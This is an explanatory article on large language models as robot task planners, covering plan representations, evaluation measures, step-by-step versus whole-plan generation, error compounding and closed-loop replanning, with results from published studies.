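# How language models plan for robots: writing steps, scoring steps, writing code and ordering tasks

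## What a robot task planner must produce

Robot task planning is the problem of deciding which actions a robot should take, and in what order, to reach a goal. For decades, roboticists usually solved it with search programs that used hand-written rules. Since about 2022, they have also used large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, to produce all or part of the plan. A person makes a request in ordinary words, such as "heat the salmon and wash the mug", and the system has to turn it into actions that a particular robot can carry out in a particular room.

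The running example is a small kitchen where a one-armed robot has to heat a piece of salmon and serve it on a plate on the counter, wash a mug, and wipe the table. Loading the microwave takes the robot 2 minutes. The microwave then runs for 4 minutes, which leaves the arm free. Serving takes 1 minute, washing the mug takes 3 minutes, and wiping the table takes 2 minutes. The salmon is in a closed fridge. The mug is on the table, so the robot must wash it before wiping the table.

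### Skills, states and goals

A task planner works with skills, which are actions the robot can already perform on command, such as pick(mug) or open(fridge), rather than driving motors directly. Engineers program some skills by hand and train others from data. *Toward General-Purpose Robots via Foundation Models* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner at this level as taking the set of skills as given and searching for a way to combine them. If the kitchen robot has no skill for peeling a potato, no plan built only from its existing skills will get the potato peeled.

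A state is a description of the world at one moment. In *Integrated Task and Motion Planning*, Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues (2020) write it as a set of variables with a value for each: where the robot is, what it is holding, where each object lies, whether the food is cooked. Even their toy example, with one robot, one pizza, one book and four locations, allows 600 combinations of values. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables, so planners try not to list the states one by one.

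What keeps the problem manageable is that most actions change very little. Each skill therefore comes with preconditions, which must be true before it can run, and effects, which are the few things it changes. Some of the kitchen robot's skills look like this:

| Skill | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| open(fridge) | hand empty, fridge closed | fridge open |
| pick(salmon) | hand empty, no closed door in front of the salmon | salmon in hand |
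| place(salmon, microwave) | salmon in hand, microwave open | salmon in microwave, hand empty |
| start(microwave) | hand empty, microwave closed | food inside is hot after 4 minutes |
| wash(mug) | hand empty, mug on table | mug clean and on the rack, hand empty |
| wipe(table) | hand empty, table clear | table clean |

A goal, like a precondition, is a list of conditions. The final state must satisfy all of them. The kitchen goal has four conditions: the salmon is hot, the salmon is on the plate, the mug is clean and the table is clean.

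These pieces give an exact definition of a plan. Call the starting state s₀ and the steps a₁, a₂ and so on up to aₖ. Each step turns one state into the next, so the steps produce a chain of states from s₀ to sₖ. The list of steps is a valid plan if every state in the chain satisfies the preconditions of the step that follows it, and sₖ satisfies the goal. One valid plan for the kitchen has twelve steps:

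```
open(fridge), open(microwave), pick(salmon), place(salmon, microwave),
close(microwave), start(microwave), close(fridge), wash(mug), wipe(table),
open(microwave), pick(salmon), place(salmon, plate)
```

The preconditions explain most of the order. With only one hand, the robot has to open the microwave before it picks up the salmon, or else put the fish down to free the hand. *Behavior Generation for the Real World* (Mengers, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar case in which a robot must put a cube in a drawer. The plan begins with the drawer handle because the drawer must be open before the robot can put the cube in.

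One step in the kitchen plan, close(fridge), has no such explanation. The goal doesn't mention the fridge, and in the formalism of Garrett and colleagues, any variable that the goal leaves out may end with any value. A search program looking for the shortest plan would therefore drop the step and leave the fridge open. Most people would consider that a mistake, but few would think to rule it out when giving the instruction.

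### Task planning and motion planning

The step pick(salmon) specifies an action but not how the arm should move. Motion planning computes that movement. Garrett and colleagues treat the position of an arm with *d* joints as a point in a *d*-dimensional space, with one coordinate for each joint. A motion planner looks for a continuous path through that space, from the arm's current position to one that achieves the step's purpose, with every point on the path satisfying a constraint. In the simplest case, the constraint is that the robot hits nothing. Carrying out one discrete step of a task plan may require a continuous path through a space of six or seven dimensions.

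*Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (Wang, Karnik and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction in different terms. High-level planning turns "make a salad" into sub-tasks such as taking the lettuce from the fridge, and low-level planning turns each sub-task into physical movement.

The two levels cannot always be solved separately. Garrett and colleagues describe a robot that must put a pot on a particular burner. If a kettle is already on that burner, the robot cannot simply pick up the pot and place it there, whatever grasp or path it chooses. It needs a different task plan that moves the kettle first. A milk carton in front of the salmon would cause the same problem in the kitchen. Searching both levels together is called task and motion planning.

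This matters for judging language models, because a list of steps can look sensible and still be physically impossible to carry out. The survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that breaking an instruction into subgoals that are each valid does not guarantee that the whole task succeeds, since the steps may omit a precondition, conflict with one another or demand a movement the robot cannot make. Research on task planning often sets the last of these problems aside by assuming, as Hu and colleagues note, that the robot can execute each step perfectly. A result obtained under that assumption is weak evidence of how often the salmon would reach the plate in a real kitchen.

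### Why roboticists turned to language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one, given the text so far. It writes longer passages, including plans, by repeatedly choosing a token and adding it to the text. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (2025) therefore treats the model as giving the probability of a plan in a given state. That probability reflects how likely the text is to come next rather than how likely the plan is to work, although the two may be correlated when the training text contains many accounts of people doing similar things successfully.

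Language models appealed to robotics researchers because their training text contains everyday knowledge. *Large language model-based task planning for service robots* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the older approach, in which an engineer describes the domain, with every action's preconditions and effects, and the problem, with its starting state and goal. This approach generally assumes a finite, predictable world and a fixed goal. Homes don't fit those assumptions, and each new appliance requires more rules. *PROGPROMPT* (Singh, Blukis and colleagues, 2022) lists what a robot would need to know to "make dinner": that a stove and a microwave can both heat things, that an oven needs preheating before the food goes in, and that heating is relevant to making dinner. A model trained on a large part of the web has many examples of all this in its training data.

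In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) asked whether language models already contained enough knowledge to plan household activities without further training. The larger models could break a request like "make breakfast" into plausible steps, but a simulated robot often could not carry them out.

A language model's general knowledge doesn't cover the particular room a robot is in. A model can learn from recipes that salmon is usually in the fridge, but not whether there is any in this fridge today. The survey *Large Model Empowered Embodied AI* (2025) gives the example of a model that responds to "clean the room" by proposing to fetch the vacuum cleaner, without checking that the household owns one. Grounding means tying the words of a plan to the objects, skills and state that are actually present. Planning systems differ largely in where this grounding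 comes from.

### Four things to ask of the model

One way to sort the systems is by what they ask the language model to supply. The answer may be a sequence of steps, a judgement of how valuable a possible next step is, a program or formal specification, or an order for tasks that somebody has already listed. In the kitchen the four kinds of output would look roughly like this, with invented numbers in the second row:

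| Family | Output in the kitchen |
|---|---|
| Sequence | "Open the fridge, open the microwave, take out the salmon, put it in the microwave…" |
| Value | open(fridge) 0.8, wash(mug) 0.6, pick(salmon) 0.1 |
| Program or specification | `if closed(fridge): open(fridge)`, or the goal `hot(salmon) and on(salmon, plate) and clean(mug) and clean(table)` |
| Order | load microwave, wash mug, wipe table, serve salmon |

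Singh and colleagues describe the difference between the first two rows as generating versus scoring. A model that generates steps can write anything, including an action the robot cannot perform. A model that scores steps avoids this problem by choosing from a list of possible actions, but someone has to draw up that list, and it becomes very long in a house full of objects. The scores can also use a value function, an estimate of future reward that engineers usually train separately. In the example, pick(salmon) scores low because the fridge is still shut.

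The third row covers two different products. A program gives the robot instructions, which can include conditions and loops that a flat list lacks. A specification states only what must be true at the end or along the way, and a conventional search program, called a solver, finds the steps. These specifications are usually written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL).

In the ordering family, the model receives the three jobs, or the pieces of them, and puts them in order without adding new tasks. Durations matter here, unlike in a simple list of steps. A robot that waits beside the microwave, serves the fish and only then turns to the mug needs 12 minutes, while the order in the table takes 8. Few systems only order tasks, and many belong to more than one family.

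Surveys divide the field in other ways. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) separates plans in text from plans in code. *Large Model Empowered Embodied AI* groups plans by whether they are in structured language, natural language or a programming language. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* also has three groups, which are language, code and skills. The overview by Wang and colleagues comes closest to the fourfold division, with text sequences, scored skills, executable code and formal specifications, but it has no separate category for ordering tasks. Bian and colleagues instead sort by the robot's input (text, vision, audio or a mixture). Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Large Language Models for Planning*, sort by whether a method adds external modules, retrains the model or searches among candidates.

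The boundaries between categories are loose, so surveys classify the same work differently. The 2023 survey counts PDDL as code, alongside Python. *Large Model Empowered Embodied AI* puts PDDL under structured language, separate from programs. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* places LLM+P, a system in which a language model writes PDDL for a solver, among the language-based plans, but puts another system that relies on a solver under code.

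In *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding*, Cohen, Liu and colleagues place the representations that language can be mapped to on a spectrum rather than in separate categories. At one end are formal symbols such as logic, which are precise and can be checked but are limited to what their designers foresaw. At the other are learned numerical representations that lead directly to movement, as in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot motion. These are more flexible but need much more data. Most language-model task planners are closer to the formal end, because even a plan in plain English normally has to be converted into skills from a fixed list.

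### Measuring a plan

Singh and colleagues define three measures that recur in experiments. Success rate is the share of attempts in which every goal condition is met. Goal-condition recall is the share of goal conditions met, so it counts partial success. Executability is the share of steps in the plan that the robot or simulator can run, whether or not they help reach the goal.

A plan can score perfectly on executability and still fail. Suppose a model writes the twelve-step kitchen plan but omits start(microwave). The robot loads the salmon, closes the door, washes the mug, wipes the table, takes the salmon out and puts it on the plate. All eleven steps run, so executability is 100%. Three of the four goal conditions hold, so recall is 75%, but the attempt counts as a failure because the salmon is cold. Huang and colleagues give the more extreme example of a robot that wanders around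 the house, where nearly all of its actions are executable but almost none are correct.

A plan can also succeed even if the robot can't run every step. Suppose the model writes all twelve steps and adds pick(oven_glove) at the start, but the kitchen has no oven glove. If the robot skips steps it cannot run, the task succeeds with an executability of 12 out of 13, or 92%. If the robot stops at the first error, it does nothing. Whether a plan succeeds therefore depends partly on the software that carries it out.

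Comparing figures from different papers also takes some care, because papers can define the same word differently. Huang and colleagues count a plan as executable only if every step uses allowed actions and recognisable objects and violates no precondition, so the plan with the missing glove is not executable. They relied on human judges for correctness, because a request such as "make breakfast" has many acceptable outcomes rather than one final state to check against.

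Success rates also depend on what counts as a goal condition. Singh and colleagues count the conditions that changed between the start and the end of a demonstration. A fridge that begins closed and ends closed has not changed, so on a literal reading a robot could leave it open and still succeed. A check of the final state also misses mistakes that the robot later corrected, such as leaving the fridge open while washing the mug. Wang and colleagues partly address this problem by reporting both the share of trials in which the robot put every object in its place and the share in which it also obeyed the task's logical constraints, including those on the order of moves.

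## Planning as writing a sequence of steps

The most direct way to get a plan from a language model is to ask for the steps and have the robot carry them out in order. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review of the field, still describes this as the main use of language models in robotics. The plan's quality depends on what the model writes, because no separate program searches for the plan.

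### The most probable plan

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM3*, treat planning as the prediction of a sequence. The model receives the starting state s₀ and the goal g in words, together with any other context c, such as a list of skills. The plan is the sequence of actions with the highest probability, and that probability splits into one factor for each step:

```
plan = the sequence a₁, a₂, …, aₖ with the highest P(a₁, a₂, …, aₖ | s₀, g, c)

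P(a₁, a₂, …, aₖ | s₀, g, c)
  = P(a₁ | s₀, g, c) × P(a₂ | a₁, s₀, g, c) × … × P(aₖ | a₁, …, aₖ₋₁, s₀, g, c)
```

The vertical bar means "given". Each factor depends on the request and the steps already written, but none includes the current state of the kitchen. When the model writes the fifth step, it has to infer from the starting state and the first four steps that the fridge is open and the robot's hand is full. A conventional planner would compute the current state from the effects of each skill.

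Finding the most probable sequence would mean comparing an enormous number of sequences, so ordinary decoding uses simpler methods. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token each time, and sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives open(fridge) a probability of 0.6 as the first step and wash(mug) 0.4. The best continuation has a probability of 0.5 after open(fridge) and 0.9 after wash(mug). Greedy decoding starts with open(fridge), so its plan has a probability of at most 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, although a plan starting with wash(mug) has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

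Beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial texts, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, compared it with an exact search in machine translation. Even when it kept 100 partial translations, beam search usually missed the most probable output. For more than half of the sentences, though, that output was useless because it was empty.

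Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, found the same thing in LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose language model. Its most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts, compared with 16% and 7.7% for two versions trained to follow instructions. Yoshida et al. argue that this can happen even with a perfectly trained model. When a request has many good answers, the probability is divided among them, so a bad answer that takes only one form can be more probable than any one of them.

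The kitchen task also has many good answers, because the robot can do the jobs in various orders. If a model gave 20 valid plans a probability of 4.5% each, and the remaining 10% to a single plan that omits start(microwave), a plan sampled at random would be valid 90% of the time, but the most probable plan would leave the salmon cold. The formula defines the goal of these planners as finding the most probable plan, so a planner could meet that goal exactly and still produce an invalid plan.

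### From a prompt to permitted skills

Engineers write a prompt that lists the robot's skills and the objects around it, usually with an example or two of a request and its plan. The model continues the text with a plan for the new request. A program then matches each step to one of the robot's skills.

Recent systems simplify the matching by giving the model a fixed format to fill in. In *A Comparison of Prompt Engineering Techniques for Task Planning and Execution*, Bode, Pätzold and colleagues (2024) gave the model five functions for controlling a simulated service robot: driving to a room, finding an object, grasping it, placing it, and ending the task. The model returned a function name and its arguments, then received a short report of the result before choosing the next function.

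Adding one worked example to the prompt raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's success at fetching an object from 22% to 100%. On a conditional task (look for a spoon, then bring a pen or a comb depending on whether it finds one), its success rose from 0% to 38%. GPT-4 Turbo, the stronger of the two models tested, already fetched objects every time without the example. The example raised its success on the conditional task from 65% to 100%, but lowered it from 90% to 65% on a task that involved spreading objects across rooms.

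Bode and colleagues also tried removing functions that could not work in the current state, such as placing an object when the robot held nothing. This raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate from 45% to 90% at spreading objects but lowered it from 90% to 65% on the conditional task. They ran each GPT-4 Turbo test only 20 times, so chance may explain some of these changes.

In 2022, Huang and colleagues had to match a language model's free text to the 47,522 steps that VirtualHome, a household simulator, allowed. They used a second language model to turn each permitted step and each phrase the planning model wrote into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that phrases with similar meanings get similar lists. Their program then chose the permitted step with the best score, which combined the similarity of the two embeddings with the probability of the original phrase.

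The program put the permitted step back into the prompt before asking for the next one. If the model wrote "take the salmon out", the plan continued from "grab salmon". Planning stopped when no permitted step scored well enough, or when most of the model's suggestions for the next step were blank. For the example in the prompt, the program picked the known task whose name was closest to the request, such as "Shave" for "Apply lotion".

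Ten human judges then decided whether each plan would complete its task, for 88 tasks in all:

| Source of the plan | Executability | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, free text | 8% | 78% |
| GPT-3, matched steps | 73% | 66% |
| Codex, free text | 18% | 65% |
| Codex, matched steps | 79% | 55% |
| People | 100% | 70% |

Matching made far more plans executable, but the judges considered fewer plans correct. The increase in executability is much too large to be noise. The drop in correctness appeared in both models but is less certain, because the correctness figures have standard errors of five to eight points.

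A plan can score well on one measure and poorly on the other, partly because a sentence can express more than a single permitted step can. "Brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste" makes sense to a human judge, but no permitted step covers all of it, and the nearest one loses part of the meaning. VirtualHome also lacked some of the actions that tasks required, so some plans ended too early. A plan can also be executable but wrong for the task. GPT-2, a much smaller model, reached 39% executability without any matching, largely by copying the example plan for a different task.

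The timing of the matching mattered almost as much as the matching itself. GPT-3's executability fell from 73% to 36% without matching, and to 40% when the program matched the steps only after the model had finished the whole plan. With this late matching, the model kept building on phrases that the robot could not use.

Newer models did not reliably solve the problem. Jeong, Byeon and colleagues (2025), in *GNN-Transformer Task Planning Enhanced with Semantic-Driven Data Augmentation*, ran the same method in VirtualHome with three later models. With GPT-4o, 89% of the steps were executable but only 6% of the tasks succeeded. With an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, 45% of the tasks succeeded. Such a large gap suggests that the method suited some models badly, so the 6% is weak evidence about GPT-4o's general ability to plan. Jeong and colleagues' own planner, trained on about 10,000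 tasks from the simulator, succeeded 63% of the time.

### Finding better examples

If one example helps, the choice of example should matter too. Song, Sadler and colleagues (2022) tested this in *LLM-Planner* on ALFRED, a set of simulated household tasks, keeping only 100 of its more than 21,000 training examples. For each new instruction, their program retrieved the nine examples with the most similar wording and put them in GPT-3's prompt. For a request to cook a potato, it would choose a plan for cooking an egg before one for cleaning a plate.

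With retrieval, 40.6% of the plans matched the reference plan exactly, compared with 17.5% with nine examples picked at random from the same 100. Song and colleagues also raised the scores of tokens that named permitted actions and objects in the room. This makes the model more likely to use words the simulator accepts, so fewer have to be matched to the simulator's terms afterwards. For example, an instruction might mention a recycling bin when the simulator has only a "GarbageCan". Without this adjustment, the share of exact matches fell by 2.5 percentage points.

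With only 100 examples, the system completed 15.8% of tasks in unfamiliar rooms when it planned once from detailed instructions. A conventional planner trained on the same examples completed 0.6%.

In another set of unfamiliar rooms, 43% of the plans matched the reference exactly, but only 14% of the tasks succeeded. Many of the correct plans must have failed when the simulated robot had to find and handle the objects.

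### Choosing positions as well as actions

A step such as "put the plate on the counter" doesn't specify where on the counter the plate should go. In LLM3, a system built by Wang, Han and colleagues, the model outputs continuous parameters as well as actions. The task is to pack boxes into a basket with a robot arm. The prompt describes two skills, pick and place, but contains no example plans. Placing a box requires two coordinates and an angle.

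The system then works in a loop before the robot moves:

1. GPT-4 Turbo writes a full sequence of actions with their parameters.
2. A motion planner tries to find a collision-free path for each action in turn, and a simulator updates the state after each success.
3. If an action fails, the program reports that the target position collides with a named object or that the arm cannot reach it.
4. The model gives a reason for the failure and writes a new plan. The loop ends when a plan reaches the goal or after 20 calls to the model.

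In step 4, one version of the system tries to keep the part of the plan that worked, and another starts over. Neither was clearly better. The first version sometimes kept adjusting the box that didn't fit, even though the problem was a box it had placed earlier.

In the version that started afresh, the explanations raised success from 60% to 100% with a medium load of boxes and from 50% to 70% with the heaviest load. When part of a medium-sized basket was out of reach, success rose from 30% to 70%. Each figure comes from only ten attempts, so a single attempt changes it by ten percentage points.

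A separate test fixed the order of actions and left only the positions to choose. Random sampling needed an average of 109.6 rounds to find positions that worked for all four boxes, while GPT-4 Turbo needed 10.8 without explanations and 7.9 with them. Most of the reduction therefore came from the model's first guesses. Calls to the motion planner, the slow part of conventional systems, fell from 663 with random sampling to 70 with GPT-4 Turbo without explanations and 53 with them.

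Random sampling is a weak baseline, however. *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning* (Mendez-Mendez, 2025) compared 16 planners that used language models against the engineered planners they were based on, in 13,750 runs. The engineered planners were faster and succeeded more often overall. The designs closest to LLM3, in which one model supplied both actions and positions, were among the least successful. Adding geometric details to the prompt led to more mistakes in the task plan.

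Extra reasoning seldom helped either. In 129 of 132 comparisons, models that answered directly did at least as well as those that reasoned first. Mendez-Mendez gave every planner 300 seconds and used fairly small, fast models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. A larger model with more time might do better, but even five minutes may be too long to wait for a plan to move some boxes.

### The whole plan or one step at a time

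A model can write all the steps before the robot moves, or write one, see what happens and write the next. Sadhu, Chen and Pesaranghader (2025), in *VESTABENCH*, compared the two on household tasks with safety requirements. One of their tasks is close to the running example: wash some salmon, heat it in the microwave and put it on the table. They used 100 tasks in VirtualHome and 50 adapted from another collection, BEHAVIOR-100. These are the success rates without any further technique, such as a second attempt after criticism:

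| Model | VirtualHome, whole plan | VirtualHome, one step at a time | BEHAVIOR-100, whole plan | BEHAVIOR-100, one step at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 10% | 42% | 32% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9% | 41% | 22% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 47% | 50% | 62% |

Writing one step at a time did better in every comparison. The models date from early 2025, so the gap between the two methods is now more informative than the absolute rates.

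Most whole plans failed because the simulator could not run them from start to finish. In VirtualHome, only 24 of GPT-4.1's 100 plans were executable, but 23 of those 24 succeeded. A model working one step at a time saw the result of each action and could attempt an impossible action without failing the whole task. The comparison doesn't show how much each advantage contributed.

In a real kitchen, the second advantage would be smaller. A robot that chooses one step at a time might pick up the salmon before noticing that the microwave is closed, and then have no free hand to open it. A simulated robot can fix this with a few extra steps, but a real one that puts the fish down on the counter leaves a mess. Choosing one step at a time also means calling the model again after every action.

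VestaBench includes environments designed to make planners fail if they rely on what is typical. In one task, the robot has to make toast, and the description of the room says that the bread is already in the toaster. The model wrote a plan as if the bread were on the kitchen table, which is quite probable as a continuation of text about making toast.

Another 30 tasks were instructions that the robot should have refused, such as washing a cooking pot in the washing machine or hiding a remote control in the microwave. The prompt told the models to answer a harmful instruction with a special "Avoid" action. Sadhu and colleagues report that the planners avoided only one or two of the 30. Checking preconditions would not catch most of these. For example, a microwave with a remote control inside will still start if the door is closed, unless someone has written a rule against it.

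### How small errors add up

A plan with more steps has more chances to fail. If each step works with probability p, independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the task, then a plan with n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. When each step is 95% reliable, a 20-step plan succeeds about 36% of the time. At 99%, it succeeds about 82% of the time. For the twelve-step kitchen plan, the figures are 54% and 89%.

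In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to find how long a task can be before the chance of success drops to a given level s, which is ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50% chance of success, the limit is about 14 steps at 95% reliability per step and 69 at 99%, roughly five times as many.

The calculation assumes that every step is equally reliable, that errors are independent and that they can't be corrected. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces a version of this argument, applied to individual tokens, to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, and objects that some tokens are much more likely to be wrong than others. Robot skills also vary in reliability, since wiping a table is easier than picking up a slippery piece of fish.

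A model's reliability can also change during a task. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then supplied words one at a time and asked for a running total. This fixed the plan, so the models could only fail in carrying it out. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still error-free. Planting mistakes in the record of earlier turns led the models to make more mistakes later. Models that reasoned before answering were not affected in this way, and GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. Adding numbers is much simpler than running a kitchen, but the result shows that it is a poor assumption that a model's error rate stays fixed.

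The formula is too pessimistic when errors cluster in the same plans. Suppose a model gets every step right in 95% of kitchens and every step wrong in the rest. On average, a step has a 95% chance of being right, and so does a whole plan of any length. Results from Jeong and colleagues suggest that errors do cluster. They show the method of Huang and colleagues succeeding on 53% of tasks that needed one to six steps and 42% of those that needed 13 to 16. Even if every short task had six steps and every long one had 13, a constant, independent error rate would predict only 26% for the long ones. Success fell less with length than the formula predicts, although the long tasks may have been easier in other ways.

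Recovering from failed steps makes an even larger difference. If the robot notices every failed step, can safely try it once more and has the same 95% chance of success the second time, each step becomes 99.75% reliable. A twenty-step plan then succeeds about 95% of the time instead of 36%. Retrying doesn't help if the first attempt broke the mug or if the robot never noticed the failure.

Studies of software agents offer some evidence on whether language models notice their mistakes. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model analyse 95 failed runs by teams of such agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The study covered only failed runs, so it cannot show how often agents catch their mistakes and succeed.

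*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, describes independent compounding as a useful null model, not a confirmed law. It finds that runs tend either to go well or to derail badly, for reasons researchers cannot yet predict. For a robot, the formula is best used as a warning about long plans that nobody checks, and it is a poor forecast of any particular system's success rate.

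### Strengths and limits

Planning by writing a sequence of steps takes little engineering. Bode and colleagues needed only five functions with descriptions, and LLM3 worked without a formal model of its skills. Users can also phrase requests in their own words. *DUPLEX* (2026), which presents a different kind of planner, credits planners that write sequences with handling new tasks without examples.

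The same paper lists violated preconditions, missing steps and invented actions as the usual failures. Models tested on VestaBench made similar mistakes, including referring to objects that did not exist. A fixed list of functions can rule out invented actions, and a list of visible objects can reduce invented objects. Neither list ensures that the steps work in the order given.

Some recent systems therefore let the model write the sequence and have another program check it. In *GAVEL* (2026), a single query produces a sequence of actions for each part of a task. A symbolic model of the room then predicts the effect of every action, repairs the violations it can, and sends the rest back to the language model with a description of what went wrong. This can catch a plan that has the robot reach into a closed fridge, but someone first has to specify what opening, grasping and placing do. That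 brings back some of the engineering that writing plans in plain words had avoided.

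## Revising the sequence while the robot acts

Some problems, such as a microwave door that sticks or a mug that slips out of the gripper, appear only during execution, so checking the plan beforehand cannot reveal them. When they occur, the robot needs a new plan.

Wang and colleagues define four terms in their study of closed-loop planners. An open-loop planner writes one plan and never changes it, while a closed-loop planner writes at least one more during the task, using updated information about the robot and its surroundings. The control horizon is the number of actions the robot carries out before the planner writes a new plan. Warm-starting means showing the model its previous plan, usually with a note of which actions worked.

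With a control horizon of three, the kitchen robot opens the fridge, opens the microwave and picks up the salmon. The model then replans the rest of the task. With warm-starting, the prompt also contains the original twelve steps, with the first three marked as done. If the microwave door had stuck, the prompt would mark open(microwave) as failed.

In the notation used earlier for open-loop planning, the model now looks for:

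```
new plan = the sequence aₜ₊₁, …, aₖ with the highest
           P(aₜ₊₁, …, aₖ | sₜ, g, c, previous plan and its results)
```

The current state sₜ replaces the starting state s₀, so the model no longer has to infer from its earlier steps whether the fridge is open. Without warm-starting, the last item after the bar is missing.

Wang and colleagues compare this to model predictive control, a standard engineering method in which a controller computes a series of moves, carries out the first few and then computes a new series. A conventional controller predicts the effect of each move with an explicit model of the machine. Here the language model has to predict those effects from its general knowledge of the physical world, so a new plan can be wrong even when the description of the room is perfect.

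Most of the systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed replan either after every action or only when an action fails, and their designers rarely explained the choice.

### Feedback after a step and during it

Inner Monologue, a 2022 system, was an early attempt to give a language model feedback in text while the robot acted. After each step, the system added a report to the model's prompt on whether the step had succeeded and what the scene now looked like. People could add comments too. The model then used this record to choose the next step.

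A report at the end of a step can come too late. *DoReMi* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that drops a box while carrying it to a table. If the robot checks only when the step is over, it walks all the way to the table before going back for the box.

In DoReMi, the language model writes a constraint along with each step. For "go to the table", the constraint might be "robot holds box". Every 0.2 seconds, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, checks whether the constraint holds. If it doesn't, the robot abandons the step, and the language model plans again with the violation added to its prompt.

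Guo and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that had to stack blocks in a given order within 20 seconds. In the hardest version, each placement could be up to 3 cm off and the arm had a 10% chance per second of dropping a block. A planner that never checked its steps succeeded 21% of the time, Inner Monologue 34% and DoReMi 55%. But Inner Monologue reached 64% when the researchers gave it perfect reports at the end of each step. The quality of the feedback seems to have mattered more here than how often it arrived. DoReMi's yes-or-no questions were easier for the vision model to answer than Inner Monologue's open-ended scene descriptions were to write.

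DoReMi's more frequent checks saved time. When the arm only had to move one block, with a 30% chance per second of dropping it, DoReMi and Inner Monologue both always succeeded. DoReMi took 3.3 seconds on average, while Inner Monologue took 4.0 even with perfect reports.

### Which mistakes replanning repairs

Wang and colleagues asked what replanning adds when nothing unexpected happens in the room. They simulated a robot arm with two skills, pick and place, in four environments:

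- putting coloured boxes into a basket
- putting household objects into a basket
- putting fruit on a plate and everything else in a basket
- making a fruit salad for someone who dislikes sour fruit, and putting the unused items in a basket

Each environment had rules about order. In the first, for example, the blue box had to go in after the red and brown boxes, and the grey box had to go in directly before or after the brown one. The rules cover seven boxes, and only 16 of the 5,040 possible orders satisfy every rule. One valid order is cyan, green, red, brown, grey, blue, black.

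The experiments used three vision-language models, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, with 50 random starting arrangements for each model in each environment. Along with pictures, the models received the coordinates of every object as text, because they could not judge positions well enough from the pictures alone. The models chose coordinates for each placement. A motion planner then carried out the actions and rejected any that would cause a collision.

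These are the averages over the 12 combinations of model and environment. The second column shows how many plans each planner could write, including the first, for a task of 14 actions:

| When the planner replans | Plans allowed | All objects placed | Objects placed and order rules obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 42% | 25% |
| After a failed action | 2 | 64% | 40% |
| Also halfway through | 4 | 72% | 50% |
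| Also every two actions | 14 | 73% | 55% |
| Halfway, without warm-starting | 4 | 46% | 26% |
| Every two actions, without warm-starting | 14 | 46% | 32% |

In all 12 settings, replanning after a failure raised the share of trials that ended with every object in place. The average increase was 21.7 percentage points, and seven of the increases were statistically significant. The closed-loop planner had little opportunity to do worse than the open-loop planner, because it started with the same plan and replaced it only if an action failed. The size of the increase is therefore more informative than its consistency across settings. One extra plan turned more than a third of the failures into successes.

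The same extra plan had no clear effect on how often the planners obeyed the order rules, which was 67% of trials without replanning and 66% with it. None of the differences in individual settings was significant. Wang and colleagues point out that the planner had only one chance to correct itself.

Another explanation is that failed actions trigger replanning. When a box collides with its neighbour, the action fails and the planner makes a new plan, but putting a box into the basket too early causes no failure. Suppose someone asks the kitchen robot to wash the mug before touching the raw fish. If the robot handles the fish first, every action still succeeds, so no failure prompts the planner to reconsider. Even if something else triggers a new plan, the robot cannot change the order of the actions it has already taken.

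### Replanning more often

A shorter control horizon should help the model order its actions, because it reconsiders its plan even when no action has failed. The planner that replanned every two actions completed the most tasks in 10 of the 12 settings, but its lead over the runner-up, which replanned halfway, was significant in only two. Wang and colleagues conclude that the control horizon makes little difference as long as the planner uses warm-starting.

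That conclusion is a little too strong for their figures. Replanning every two actions raised the task completion rate by an average of 15 percentage points over replanning only after a failure. By the same statistical test, it was significantly better in seven settings and significantly worse in one. But it also allowed many more plans, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of fresh information from that of extra attempts.

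The one large loss shows how more frequent replanning can be harmful. When Llama 4 Maverick packed boxes, it completed 80% of tasks if it replanned only after a failure, but 31% if it replanned every two actions. It placed the boxes worse, though the order of its plans was fine, probably because each new plan could replace good coordinates with bad ones. Replanning can also harm the order, since a model that reconsiders a correct sequence may replace it with a wrong one.

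### Showing the model its last plan

Wang and colleagues tested warm-starting by removing the previous plan and its results from the prompts of two planners, the one that replanned halfway and the one that replanned every two actions. They tested each planner in 12 settings, which gave 24 comparisons. Warm-starting raised task completion in 21 of them, and 13 of those gains were significant. The average gain was 28.2 percentage points in those 21 comparisons and 24 points across all 24.

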